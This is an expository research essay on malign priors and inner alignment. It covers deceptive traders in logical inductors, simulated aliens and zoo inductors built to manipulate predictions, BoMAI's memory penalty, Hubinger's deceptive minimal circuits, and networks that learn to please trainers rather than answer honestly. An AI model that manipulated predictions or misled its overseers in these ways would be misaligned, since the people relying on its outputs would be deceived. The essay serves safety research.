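Christiano considers both worries serious obstacles in theory. He says it is unclear how serious they are in practice, but sees a reasonable chance that they will cause real trouble. He would prefer to address them by giving the system a prior so good that no hypothesis inside it can do better.

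### Traders who lose on purpose

Logical induction has a version of the same problem, because its user relies on the traders for logical updates. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Christiano noted that some traders may be consequentialists who make bad predictions to influence us in ways they want. Logical inductors have good properties in the limit, but he concludes that we shouldn't trust their judgments at any finite time, even after they have run for more than long enough to incorporate every logical fact we know.

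Suppose a trader has made $1,000 by betting honestly on digits of pi. The market would price the sentence "this machine will work" at 90 cents, but the trader wants people to abandon the machine. To hold the price at 10 cents, it must sell to everyone who wants to buy at that price. If the other traders want 500 shares, it takes in $50 and owes $500 if the sentence is true. The lie then costs it $450, so it can afford two of them. If nobody settles the question, it never has to pay, although the possible loss still counts against its budget.

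*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that can mislead an agent without losing money. The agent may take either $5 or $10. It checks the market's estimate of what each choice would bring and takes whichever looks better. The trader, which holds most of the market's money, bets that taking the $5 would bring $5 and that taking the $10 would bring less than that, so the agent takes the $5. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take the action it concerns. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate and the other is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

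One fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally, but a single bad action could be disastrous. A commenter adds that this example has an easier fix, since the agent could prove the reward for each action, but that the problem returns when it can't. The rich, hostile trader is a worst-case assumption, but another commenter defends taking it seriously, partly because the universal prior may be malign.

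### A bargain over a digit of pi

The problems so far arise when a prior includes too few logical facts, or gets them through untrustworthy agents. Both are reasons to put as many logical facts as possible into the prior from the start. Some decision theorists want the opposite, because in some cases an agent does better if its prior leaves a fact out.

The standard case is called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary predictor who is always right, looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 had it been even. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth

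½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Once you know that the digit is even, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. Paying looks like a loss as soon as you are more than about 99 per cent confident that the digit is even, so you can change your mind without a proof. If you know beforehand that this will happen, you will want to bind yourself to pay, or rewrite yourself as someone who would. Decision theorists call this reflective instability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents avoid it and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

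With an ordinary coin, an updateless agent pays because it still judges policies by the probabilities it had before the toss. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* asks whether the same reasoning forces an agent to keep an unchanging prior over mathematics. If so, the agent would have to pay for the sake of gains in worlds it knows to be impossible, even if the mathematical fact replacing the coin were as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

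Many people think the case is unfair, because Omega has to work out what you would have done if pi had been different. Omega might find the place in your program that computes the digit and replace the answer. But your program might compute the same digit in several other ways, some of them well hidden, and then Omega's result depends on which ones it finds. Suppose you already know all the digits, and Omega plays this game with many of them. If Omega changes only what you are told, you will suspect a trick whenever it gives you the wrong digit, so you can choose to pay only in those cases. You then collect $10,000 for every odd digit and refuse to pay for every even one, which averages $5,000 a game. If Omega changes everything you know about the digit, it finds that you would have refused, and you get nothing. An agent who knows none of the digits and always pays averages $4,950, so knowing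 the digits can help or hurt, depending on how Omega constructs the impossible case.

One version avoids the impossible case. While nobody can yet compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability that you will pay if it turns out to be even. Later, if the digit is odd, you win the $10,000 with that probability. This is an ordinary forecast by someone who doesn't know the digit, and a known policy of paying is again worth $4,950. Secrets work similarly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that people who don't have a secret may act evasively anyway, so that their evasiveness reveals nothing when they do have one. The problem is therefore not limited to imaginary predictors, though large bargains over digits of pi are presumably rare.

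### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen asks for a *thin logical prior*, which would let an agent judge policies without first learning the facts those policies depend on. It should have these properties.

- Computing the prior more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. If it did, the agent's probabilities, and so its choices, would shift even though nobody had told it anything.
- The prior must represent what different policies would lead to, or it can't be used to choose between them.
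- The agent must be able to benefit from computations. The policy may say "run this program and act on the answer", and the prior must be able to value that.
- The prior should be thin and not merely small. A small prior would be a fixed set of beliefs that the agent uses once, to decide what to compute next. The agent would then be stable in a trivial sense, but nobody could say much about how it would behave later.

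The prior could be a rule that takes a list of supposed results of computations and returns probabilities for everything else. The agent could then ask what it would have believed if a finished computation had given a different answer. Benson-Tilsen allows some facts to be built into the prior from the start, because nobody can use those facts to create a conflict between the agent and its earlier self.

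Existing priors don't qualify. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt, which scores each complete theory, consistent or not, by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement gets the highest score of any theory that includes it. This approach runs into trouble when Omega has to evaluate a claim such as "if this digit were different, the agent would pay".

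*Universal inductors* offered another approach to the separation a thin prior needs. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is shown no theorems, so its user can supply facts later by conditioning on them. However, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a powerful one already contains the digits of pi, because a short program prints them all. A program that prints them with one digit changed must be longer, since it also has to specify which digit.

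For a typical position around 10,000, this takes roughly 13 more bits in the universal prior, so the wrong digit has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the digit is even, a policy of paying is then worth about $1 − $100 = −$99. The inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is dealing with, but the bargain requires uncertainty about the result of a computation.

### Can one prior do both jobs?

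A thin prior would be very vulnerable to Christiano's argument if its user also made predictions with it. Suppose the data are the parities of 1,000 distant digits of pi, and the prior gives each one a probability of one half, for a total log loss of 1,000 bits. If the prior also contains a 300-bit program that computes the digits, that program starts 300 bits behind, catches up after 300 digits and finishes 700 bits ahead. Any agent that can do the same calculation gets the same advantage, whatever its aims.

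Christiano needs the prior to account for the digit before some hypothesis uses it to win, while Benson-Tilsen needs the prior to leave it out, so no single set of probabilities can satisfy both. But they want the probabilities for different purposes. You can be certain that the digit is even and still hand over the $100, because you chose a policy of paying before you knew. A system could therefore predict using everything it knows and choose its policies using probabilities that leave some of that knowledge out.

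*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that a logical inductor that has run for a short time choose a policy for using the knowledge of an inductor that runs for longer. This handles several of the standard cases but, according to the post, is unlikely to provide the insight that a real solution would. The post also leaves open how long the first inductor should run. *Two Types of Updatelessness* warns that an inductor stopped too early may choose a terrible policy, and finds no clear line between knowing too little and knowing too much.

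The post raises the awkward case of a bargain over whether a large number is prime. Suppose, for example, that Omega pays $10,000 if a certain number near 10^100 is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime.

| What the prior takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 50% | $4,950 |
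| How rare primes of this size are | 0.43% | −$56 |
| Also that this number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide it | 1.30% | $32 |
| A full test, which finds a factor | 0% | −$100 |

Each row uses more knowledge than the one above, but the recommendation changes from paying to refusing, back to paying, and then to refusing again. The mathematics doesn't determine which row to stop at. Stopping at the first is clearly bad, because anyone who always gave a number an even chance of being prime would lose heavily to a predictor who offered this bargain on randomly chosen numbers. The right choice also depends on how Omega chose the question. If it searches for complicated falsehoods and offers a prize if they are true, you shouldn't pay, however unsure you are.

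A better guide is what the other party will hold fixed. Suppose Omega asks you for $1 if a hidden bit is 0 and pays you $2 if it is 1, again only if you would have paid. A clue, equally likely to be 0 or 1, matches the bit three times in four. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. If Omega keeps the clue the same when it considers what you would have done, you do better to look first and agree to pay only if the clue is 1. Agreeing is then worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and refusing when the clue is 0 is worth nothing, so the average is 62.5 cents. But if the clue might have been different in the case Omega considers, you may do better to choose a policy before looking.

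On this view, a prior should take in every logical fact except those on which somebody will reward the agent for having chosen in ignorance. This mostly favours Christiano. The reasoners he fears gain weight from facts such as "I exist" and "this language is an arbitrary choice", and no obvious bargain would reward an agent for ignoring them. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, also accepts that an agent might have good reason to bind its later self, but objects that people apply this reasoning to anthropic questions even when no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind the later one. An agent that has always known it exists has no past ignorance to preserve, so at least this improvement to the prior doesn't conflict with keeping it thin.

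## Can the missing updates be written into the prior, or made unnecessary by limits on computation?

The obvious repair is to build the anthropic update into the prior. The theorist Jessica Taylor explores this in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, going through a series of repairs and asking how a determined civilisation could get round each one.

The first is a naturalized inductor, which would consider only places where a physical learner receives the data. Simulators have an advantage in the universal prior because they ignore all other places, and they would lose it if the inductor ignored those places too.

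### Inductors in zoos

The simulators can respond by creating more places that qualify. Taylor supposes that alien civilisations build a great many naturalized inductors and feed each one their guess at the data the humans will enter, followed by bits that would let the aliens take over the humans' system, such as a manipulative message. If they guess well, most inductors that have received data like the humans' belong to aliens. The humans' inductor has no data that distinguishes it from the others, so most anthropic theories imply that it should predict the bits the aliens chose.

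Here the learner makes the anthropic update correctly, and the update itself leads it to the aliens.

Taylor argues that a learner able to detect simulations could still be fooled, because the aliens needn't simulate anything. They could use a few of the many galaxies as zoos, filled with real planets and hidden nanobots like the replicas in Dai's example. The people and computers on these planets would be as real as any others, so a test for simulations would not detect the zoos.

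### Weighting by influence

A natural Earth still differs from a zoo in that its inhabitants can affect far more of the universe. Taylor therefore considers weighting each inductor in proportion to how much depends on the decisions people make with it.

Suppose there is one original planet and a million copies. If they all count equally, the inductor should give itself about one chance in a million of being on the original. If the original counts for a billion times as much as each copy, the probability becomes

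10^9 / (10^9 + 10^6) = 0.999.

Now suppose the aliens give every zoo access to a region of space that is worthless but scores highly on the measure of influence. If this makes each copy seem a thousand times as influential as it is, the probability drops to a half. If it makes each copy seem a million times as influential, the probability drops to one in a thousand.

The designers would have to get the measure right before the learner had learned anything. For example, Taylor says an inductor should get more weight if it is near regions that are more habitable for humans. But finding out which regions are habitable requires induction. She is pessimistic about this repair and reports that Christiano was too.

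Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, doubts that anyone has to write such a measure by hand. If aliens have probably made copies of you that are about to see something strange, she thinks you should take seriously the possibility that you are a copy. But if the original can affect much more than the copies can, an agent that cares about consequences will act as if it were the original. The humans in Matolcsi's Oracle story needed to reason this way.

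However, this requires the agent to have the right values. It could, for example, infer them from the behaviour of a human teacher. If the aliens can corrupt its predictions about the teacher, they can corrupt its values too. Kosoy accepts that her argument only moves the problem elsewhere.

### The agent's own code

Kosoy's proposal for the prior is more modest. She would be satisfied if the correct hypothesis had a probability somewhere near that of the malicious ones, leaving the agent's method of learning and acting to deal with the remaining uncertainty. She suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in only a few bits, so that "find the place in space and time where this code exists" becomes a short instruction. The designers might also let hypotheses refer as briefly to models of physics that they supply.

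In the earlier made-up example, the simulators led by 20 bits because the direct program needed 50 bits to pick out a predictor. If the agent's code reduces the 50 bits to 5, the simulators are 25 bits behind. But they can run the same code. If every copy counts equally, a million copies would recover about 20 bits, leaving the simulators 5 bits behind, with a probability of about 3 per cent. That is roughly the position Kosoy wants, though the probability is still uncomfortably high for an irreversible decision.

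*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests a more drastic approach based on a proposed field called metacosmology, which would study which simple laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants would want and what resources they would have. The answers would give a probability distribution over detailed simulation hypotheses. In principle, designers could use that distribution to write an "atheist prior" that excludes these hypotheses altogether.

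Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The research could also be hazardous, because people who learn what simulators want become easier to influence. She says these people would need to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail. The same applies to an AI, since its knowledge of metacosmology determines how much influence potential simulators have over it.

A prior that excludes simulations would still allow Taylor's zoos. And if the prior gave every simulation hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence could ever raise that probability, even if we were in a simulation and its operators announced themselves.

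### Learners inside the world

The source-code proposal needs a definition of what it means for part of the world to run a program. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) offers one as part of a formal theory of naturalized induction.

A learner like AIXI goes wrong when it treats itself as separate from its environment. The laws of physics don't specify an observer, so each hypothesis needs bridge rules, which translate physical states into the agent's observations and its actions back into physics. These rules may well be longer than the laws themselves. Simulators can arrange their universe so that its bridge rules are very short, which makes the agent overwhelmingly confident that it is in their simulation.

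A bridge rule of a thousand bits may add only a thousand bits to the universal prior's log loss, but Kosoy and Appel argue that learning can take much longer for an agent that has to act. If a door opens only to a password of n binary digits, the password adds about n bits to the description of the world, but finding it can take about 2^n attempts, or about a million when n is 20.

Another of their examples is a towel thrown over a camera. "All the pixels turn black" is a simple event from the camera's point of view, so a hypothesis that physics changes at that moment is only slightly longer than one that says it doesn't. The same event takes a very long description in terms of particles and fields. An agent that measures simplicity from its own viewpoint will therefore be far too uncertain about what happens under the towel.

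In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the program's output could not have been different without the world's physical state also being different. By this test, a calculator displaying the result of a sum runs the addition, but a stone next to it doesn't. The agent finds itself by working out on which inputs the world runs the agent's source code, so it no longer needs a bridge rule.

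This test makes sense only if the agent can be uncertain about what programs output, so the theory depends on a form of logical uncertainty. The theory represents that uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set.

The theory would remove the advantage that simulators get from short bridge rules. But Kosoy and Appel have so far worked out only the basic mathematics of the bridge transform, for finite sets of programs and physical states and a fixed time horizon. They say they haven't yet proved any improved bounds on the agent's losses. Resistance to simulators is a reason to develop the theory, but no theorem guarantees it yet.

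The theory also places strange restrictions on what an agent can value. Other things being equal, a world that runs more programs can never be worse than one that runs fewer, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, even though most people can imagine worse ones.

### When the prior also predicts the agent

A more direct approach is to keep the universal prior but use it to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions and observations as one sequence produced by one program.

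Their negative result uses a very easy environment, which returns the bit the agent has just chosen. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct observations so far tends to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit. The ordinary AIXI mixture has bounded loss on the same sequence because it includes the copying environment among its hypotheses.

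The failure occurs because the agent's actions now count as evidence about the environment. A program that predicts the actions well gains weight, even if it is worse at predicting the observations. An adversary who chooses the actions can exploit this to keep the predictor from learning.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that rescaling the probabilities for the next bit to add up to one is enough for the joint predictor to eventually learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They suspect the result doesn't extend to environments with random elements, but the question is open.

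Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The bad sequence of actions is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that joint AIXI's own behaviour is probably too hard to compute for any hypothesis in its prior to describe. The history of its interaction with an environment may therefore match none of its hypotheses, and dominance guarantees nothing about such a history.

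Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI built on reflective oracles, which let programs make predictions about one another. That agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include the truth about its own situation. A program can also approximate it, given unlimited time. But the construction still assumes unbounded computing power. None of these theorems concerns simulators. They show when a learner inside the world can learn at all, and the question of whether its prior is malign arises only if it can.

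### Charging for time

The other family of repairs leaves the anthropic update out and tries to make simulated civilisations too expensive. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced, favours programs that are fast as well as short. A simple version gives a program that is ℓ bits long and runs for t steps a weight of

2^−ℓ / t.

Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit, the same as making the program one bit longer.

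A penalty that grows with the logarithm of the running time is quite mild. Suppose one model of the person in the sealed room represents only the room, while another simulates a universe full of zoos and takes 10^100 times as long. The second model's penalty is larger by log₂ 10^100, or about 332 bits. That would be decisive if the two programs were of similar length. But in the earlier comparison, the agents had a 9,793-bit advantage over the direct program, which also simulated a whole universe and so would receive much the same penalty as they would.

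The agents also lose time by making predictions from inside a simulated world. Discussing his own work on the problem, Michael Cohen said he was 97 per cent confident that this would make them at least twice as slow as a program built for the purpose, and 75 per cent confident that having to evolve life would slow them down egregiously. The speed prior above penalises a twofold slowdown by only one bit, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second claim. His critics replied that a simpler reasoner than an evolved civilisation could avoid most of the delay. On some machines, a flaw in the simulated physics might let the agents run code directly, as exec let programmers escape the ten-letter language.

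Taylor objects to the speed prior on different grounds. A hypothesis could consist of some laws of physics and an efficient reasoner, similar to a logical inductor, that estimates what an observer under those laws would see. The reasoner might conclude that Earth is probably in a zoo and predict accordingly. This hypothesis could be short and fast because it never explicitly represents or runs the aliens' universe.

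A commenter doubts this, asking whether the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they send. They also can't see why a zoo Earth should have more weight than an Earth that nobody controls, unless a great many kinds of zoo each have about as much weight as the real Earth. The first doubt is stronger for some attacks than for others, so the speed prior may protect better against elaborate manipulation than against a single false answer. If the aliens' plan depends on a long, carefully written message, the reasoner has to work out the message, which may take as much thought as the aliens put into it. If they only want to change a single yes to a no, a rough idea of their aims might be enough.

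### A strict time limit

A stricter rule would exclude slow programs entirely. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes giving equal weight to every program of N bits and stopping each one after T steps. This still favours simple predictors. For any complete k-bit program, 2^(N−k) of the 2^N programs begin with it. If the machine ignores the bits that follow, these all behave the same way and together have 2^−k of the weight. This gives the familiar bound that the total loss exceeds that of any fast enough k-bit predictor by at most k bits.

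One reply is that limiting programs to T steps will usually exclude our own universe too, because its physics takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The true laws of physics would then have no weight. The remaining programs would be those that predict well within T steps, and one of them might be a more efficient learner with a better prior and its own aims.

The proposal's defender isn't troubled by losing the true laws, since most of science outside particle physics consists of approximations that are easy to compute. The critic replies that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the simplicity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The theory of evolution, for example, is simple even though the details of any actual evolutionary history are complicated.

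They also disagree about whether the inner learner would have much weight. The defender argues that a learner that finds and runs some predictor is almost never the shortest way to write that predictor. The critic thinks that in a moderately complex world, many learners take fewer bits to describe than the world does. The critic's claim seems right for a learner that can work out the details of the world from the data. The loss bound doesn't help here, just as it didn't help against simulated agents who save their lies. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a good explanation of why the bound would exclude such learners.

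A time limit therefore has a drawback besides the loss of accurate physics. When a prior allows less computation, its direct hypotheses can reflect fewer logical facts, which leaves more for a clever inner reasoner to add.

### Are the smallest circuits safe?

Christiano suspected that an extreme penalty on computation would avoid this problem. In *Open question* (2018), he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a consequentialist that predicts well only because this serves its own aims. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops, so it needs new gates for every step, whereas a program can repeat one instruction a billion times without getting longer. The smallest circuit therefore wastes no computation.

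His intuition is that a daemon has to use some gates for deciding whether to predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out this reasoning and solve the problem equally well, and it could never decide to stop predicting well.

He couldn't turn this into a proof. The terms are hard to define, and someone might have scrambled the daemon's reasoning so thoroughly that no efficient method could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on a practical method for building it from the larger one.

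The problem must also be one that can be solved without representing consequentialist reasoning. A circuit that predicts the moves of a scheming opponent in a game must represent the scheming. The person in the sealed room is also a consequentialist, so even an ideal predictor of what she will say must reproduce much of her reasoning about her aims.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a conditional argument that the smallest circuit could still be dangerous.

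1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify an image using a set of training examples supplied with it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. This could happen if the quickest search looks for simple policies, since the simplest ones may have aims of their own.
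3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, which begins by drawing one of them at random.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

The fastest way to search for a policy won't necessarily find the fastest policy, because the penalty on computation applies to the circuit that does the searching, not to the policy it finds. This argument might fail if a circuit could be made to search only for minimal circuits, but Hubinger leaves open how to do that.

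The formal step is sound but adds little to the argument. A commenter points out that it doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive", or even the assumption that the circuit searches. The step shows that a set of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if a single such task does, which makes two open questions equivalent without answering either.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Another commenter asks why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have the right one built in. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but the smallest circuit can contain things that nobody knows how to write. Hubinger replies that built-in answers take up too many gates as the number of tasks grows. If a learning method takes a million gates and each stored policy takes a thousand, learning needs fewer gates once there are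 more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter accepts that a plain table of answers would eventually need more gates than learning, but expects good direct methods to need fewer. That expectation is plausible for a narrow family of problems and much less so for a learner that must predict anything.

Christiano doesn't think the question matters much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour short descriptions. Neural networks do this partly through weight sharing, which uses the same adjustable numbers in many places. For example, an image network might apply one grid of nine numbers at 10,000 positions instead of using 90,000 separate numbers.

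Taylor thinks networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In the Game of Life, every cell follows the same rule at every step, so a large network with sharing could learn the rule once and simulate a whole universe. A network without sharing would have to learn the rule separately for each cell at each step, which means 10^12 copies for a grid of a million cells run for a million steps. A civilisation seems unlikely to arise by accident in such a network. But the argument is informal, and few people would want to use these networks, since they would have to relearn anything they learned about one part of an image for every other part. Taylor suggests looking for a similar argument that covers networks with sharing.

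### Charging for memory

The most developed result of this kind penalises memory use. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It works in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's rewards, so nothing it does to the outside world can increase them.

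But BoMAI has to learn this. It could hypothesise that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses have made the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into arranging a change later, so the prior has to favour the first.

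Cohen and colleagues do this by limiting how much a hypothesis can compute during an episode. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory, but while an episode is running it has only ℓ cells to write on. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

During an episode, a model of the first kind only has to track the room, and it can update its representation of the outside world afterwards. A model of the second kind must also track the outside effects of BoMAI's actions before it can output the reward, which should take more cells.

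Suppose the dangerous model needs ten extra cells, but its shorter program gives it a 40-bit advantage. If β is 1/2, the extra cells reduce that advantage by ten bits, so the model is 30 bits ahead. If β is 1/1,000, they reduce it by about 100 bits, so the model is about 60 bits behind.

The safety theorem concerns the single most probable model, which BoMAI uses to plan. As β approaches zero, the probability that this model is always benign from some episode onwards approaches one. A model is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the episode have caused. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often.

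Both results assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, which makes the agent impossible to use in practice. The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues examined the better-performing half of the agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard and found that those in larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modeling a larger system takes more memory, but it falls far short of establishing the assumption.

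The guarantee is also only eventual, as it was for logical induction. The theorem gives no episode by which BoMAI will be safe, and making β smaller can delay accurate predictions. If β is 2^−100 and an accurate model of the room needs a million cells, that model starts 100 million bits behind one that uses no memory. BoMAI's predictions could be useless until the data make up the difference.

The memory penalty also gives only limited protection against simulated civilisations, because it applies only during episodes. Between episodes, a model could simulate a whole civilisation without penalty, and its inhabitants could plan for as long as they liked. They would then have to fit their plan into the few memory cells available while the operator is in the room. If they correctly predicted everything that happened and misled BoMAI only about actions it never took, the data would not expose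 them. The second assumption rules this out by requiring that any such plan take up more memory than the truth, but nobody has proved this.

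## Can a better prior be learned, or a flawed one used safely?

With penalties on time and memory, designers still have to write the prior themselves. In 2020 Christiano proposed getting it from people's judgements instead, an approach he called "learning the prior". A system would search for the set of beliefs that people find most credible and that also fits all the data.

### From human judgements to a prior

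Suppose a planning office has a large set of old questions with known answers, D, and a set of new questions about the coming years, D*. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D*. Christiano objects that this approach uses a prior that nobody chose. The prior depends on details of the training method, such as whether it favours small weights, and the forecasts may be far from what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

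If D is small, the office can hire someone to study it and make the forecasts. If D* has too many questions for her to answer, she can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to predict her answers to the rest. The network then only has to extend her answers to other questions from the same pool, which networks do fairly well, while she uses her own judgement for the harder step from the past to the future.

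But nobody can study billions of examples, so Christiano suggests the following procedure.

1. Write a statement of background beliefs, Z. It might contain a few forecasting models, some assumptions and some estimates, including uncertain ones such as "this rate is between 2 and 3".
2. Ask people how plausible Z is on its face. Call the answer Prior(Z).
3. Show people Z and a single question x, and ask what they would predict if they took Z for granted. Train a network f to imitate their answers on questions from both D and D*.
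4. Search for the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum covers every question x in D and its known answer y.
5. Use f with the winning Z to answer the questions in D*.

The score in step 4 is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so one bit of better fit offsets one bit of a statement's implausibility. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

Suppose one statement is that a river floods whenever more than 80 millimetres of rain falls upstream in a day, and another is that it does so only until the end of this year. Both fit the past equally well, but people might find the second a million times less plausible, a difference of about 20 bits. A network trained only on past floods could learn either rule, depending on the quirks of its training.

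One reader asked whether this only moves the problem to f, which is itself a network with an odd prior. Christiano replied that f is trained on a random sample of the questions it will have to answer, so its average performance in training should carry over. He conceded that this doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose f learns from N answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards.

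Training rewards the network f only for imitating what people would say given Z, not for predicting the data. Any useful fact about the data therefore has to go into Z, where people can judge it. Christiano compares the people to the programming language of a universal prior and Z to the program, with how plausible people find Z taking the place of program length.

### A prior that nothing inside it can beat

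Christiano's standard for success is competitiveness, meaning that the system should not be able to learn an inner prior that predictably does better than the outer one, judged by the beliefs we would endorse. The outer prior needn't be perfect, since any real system has limited computing power. But if training produces a better prior inside the system, a better one was achievable, and an indirect hypothesis can use it to take over the predictions.

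In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post presenting work by Michael Cohen and his co-authors, he contrasts this with writing down the right prior by hand. He finds the handwritten approach frightening because an attacker can exploit any gap the designers leave. If agents inside a hypothesis notice that certain decisions matter more than others, a competitive system should detect this too, even if nobody has listed it as a defect.

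Kosoy is more optimistic about repairing defects one by one. She argues, much as interstice did about the choice of machine, that attackers favoured by a biased prior will aim at universes like their own, so most biases would reduce both the weight of the truth and the attackers' advantage in our universe. Christiano doubts that the written prior and our real one could match closely enough for this.

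One of her repairs aims to reduce the advantage that simulators get from short rules for reading out predictions. She suggests drawing the physics from the universal prior, then drawing the reading rule separately as a random machine that may have a very large number of states. Every hypothesis can then use a complicated reading rule with little extra penalty, so a short one is no longer much of an advantage.

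Christiano had considered something similar and worried about giant universes that run every possible program, leaving the reading rule to select the useful one. Kosoy replied that selecting a program of n bits requires a particular machine with at least about n states, and a random machine with m states contains that machine with a probability of roughly m^−n. If m is 1,000 and n is 100, the probability is 10^−300, compared with about 10^−30 for writing the program out directly. Kosoy's reply answers Christiano's example, but neither of them proves that the repaired prior has no other gap.

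Competitiveness would deal with even the gaps that nobody has thought of. However, it is a standard that doesn't include a method for meeting it, and checking whether a system meets it requires comparing the system with beliefs that nobody has been able to write down.

### When Z is a library

Reading a few pages of background beliefs won't make anyone a great forecaster. Christiano admits that the simple version wouldn't even match a person who had spent years practising on D. To do better, Z might have to be as large as a library, and then no single person could read it all or judge what follows from it.

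He therefore wants AI systems to help the judges. In debate, two systems argue about what to predict if everything in Z is true, and each quotes short passages to a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants that have learned to answer easier ones. Both methods are also research proposals, and here they would have to produce sensible probabilities as well as correct answers.

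If Z is trillions of words long, nobody can store it in the usual way either. Another network could produce whichever part the judges ask for. Christiano doubts that this would work for a single long text. He prefers a tree of descriptions in which each one leads to slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read.

A library's plausibility is also hard to judge. Suppose it contains 1,000 claims, each 99 per cent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000, but if they all follow from one theory, it may be 99 per cent. Real claims depend on one another in much more complicated ways. The judges may only need to say whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, but even that requires them to notice how the change affects everything else.

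The most serious difficulty is that the network that has to search for Z starts with the old prior. One reader asked how anyone could get a prior known to be safe from one that might be malign. Any agent able to influence the search would want a Z that reads well but is wrong in one important place, and would try to make Z look safe to whatever tools people used to inspect it. The only defences the reader could think of were a search too weak to hide such a flaw or inspection good enough to find it.

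The plausibility score rules out crude tricks like the river that stops flooding at the end of the year, but it helps much less against a well-informed lie in a trillion words. The search may also be much harder than training a network on D directly, so people who skip it would have an advantage. Christiano was excited by the approach but thought it very possible that it would fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

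### Facts that nobody can check

He was excited because of a problem he calls inaccessible information. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a society that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its people record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately. They can check where Mars will be next week. But if they want to know why Mars moves as it does, they have no correct explanations to train the network on.

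Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives them the facts they can check also gives them this one. Alice's next words are accessible, but her thoughts may not be, even if the network predicts her words by representing her thoughts.

If people train the network to answer questions about her thoughts anyway, rewarding answers that are consistent and plausible, it could learn either to translate its model of her mind into words or to predict which answer its trainers will like best. Both methods give true answers wherever the trainers can check. Christiano fears the second will be simpler, because it reuses the network's existing model of people, while translation needs new machinery. If translation took 300 extra bits and pleasing the trainers took 50, a prior based on length would favour pleasing them by 250 bits.

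Christiano suggests that an honest network might need slightly less computation, because it can skip deciding strategically what to say. But he is unsure how to use this, since choosing the model that needs the least computation instead of the simplest one would make the system less competitive. A reader doubted that the difference is large, because an honest network still has to decide which truths to mention and how to phrase them.

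*Notes on Learning the Prior* traces such failures to a network's inductive bias, its tendency to fit the data in some ways rather than others. A network may even predict uncheckable facts correctly during training, then stop doing so once it expects no further correction. Christiano's procedure is meant to avoid this by having people, with help, say what Z implies about the uncheckable questions too.

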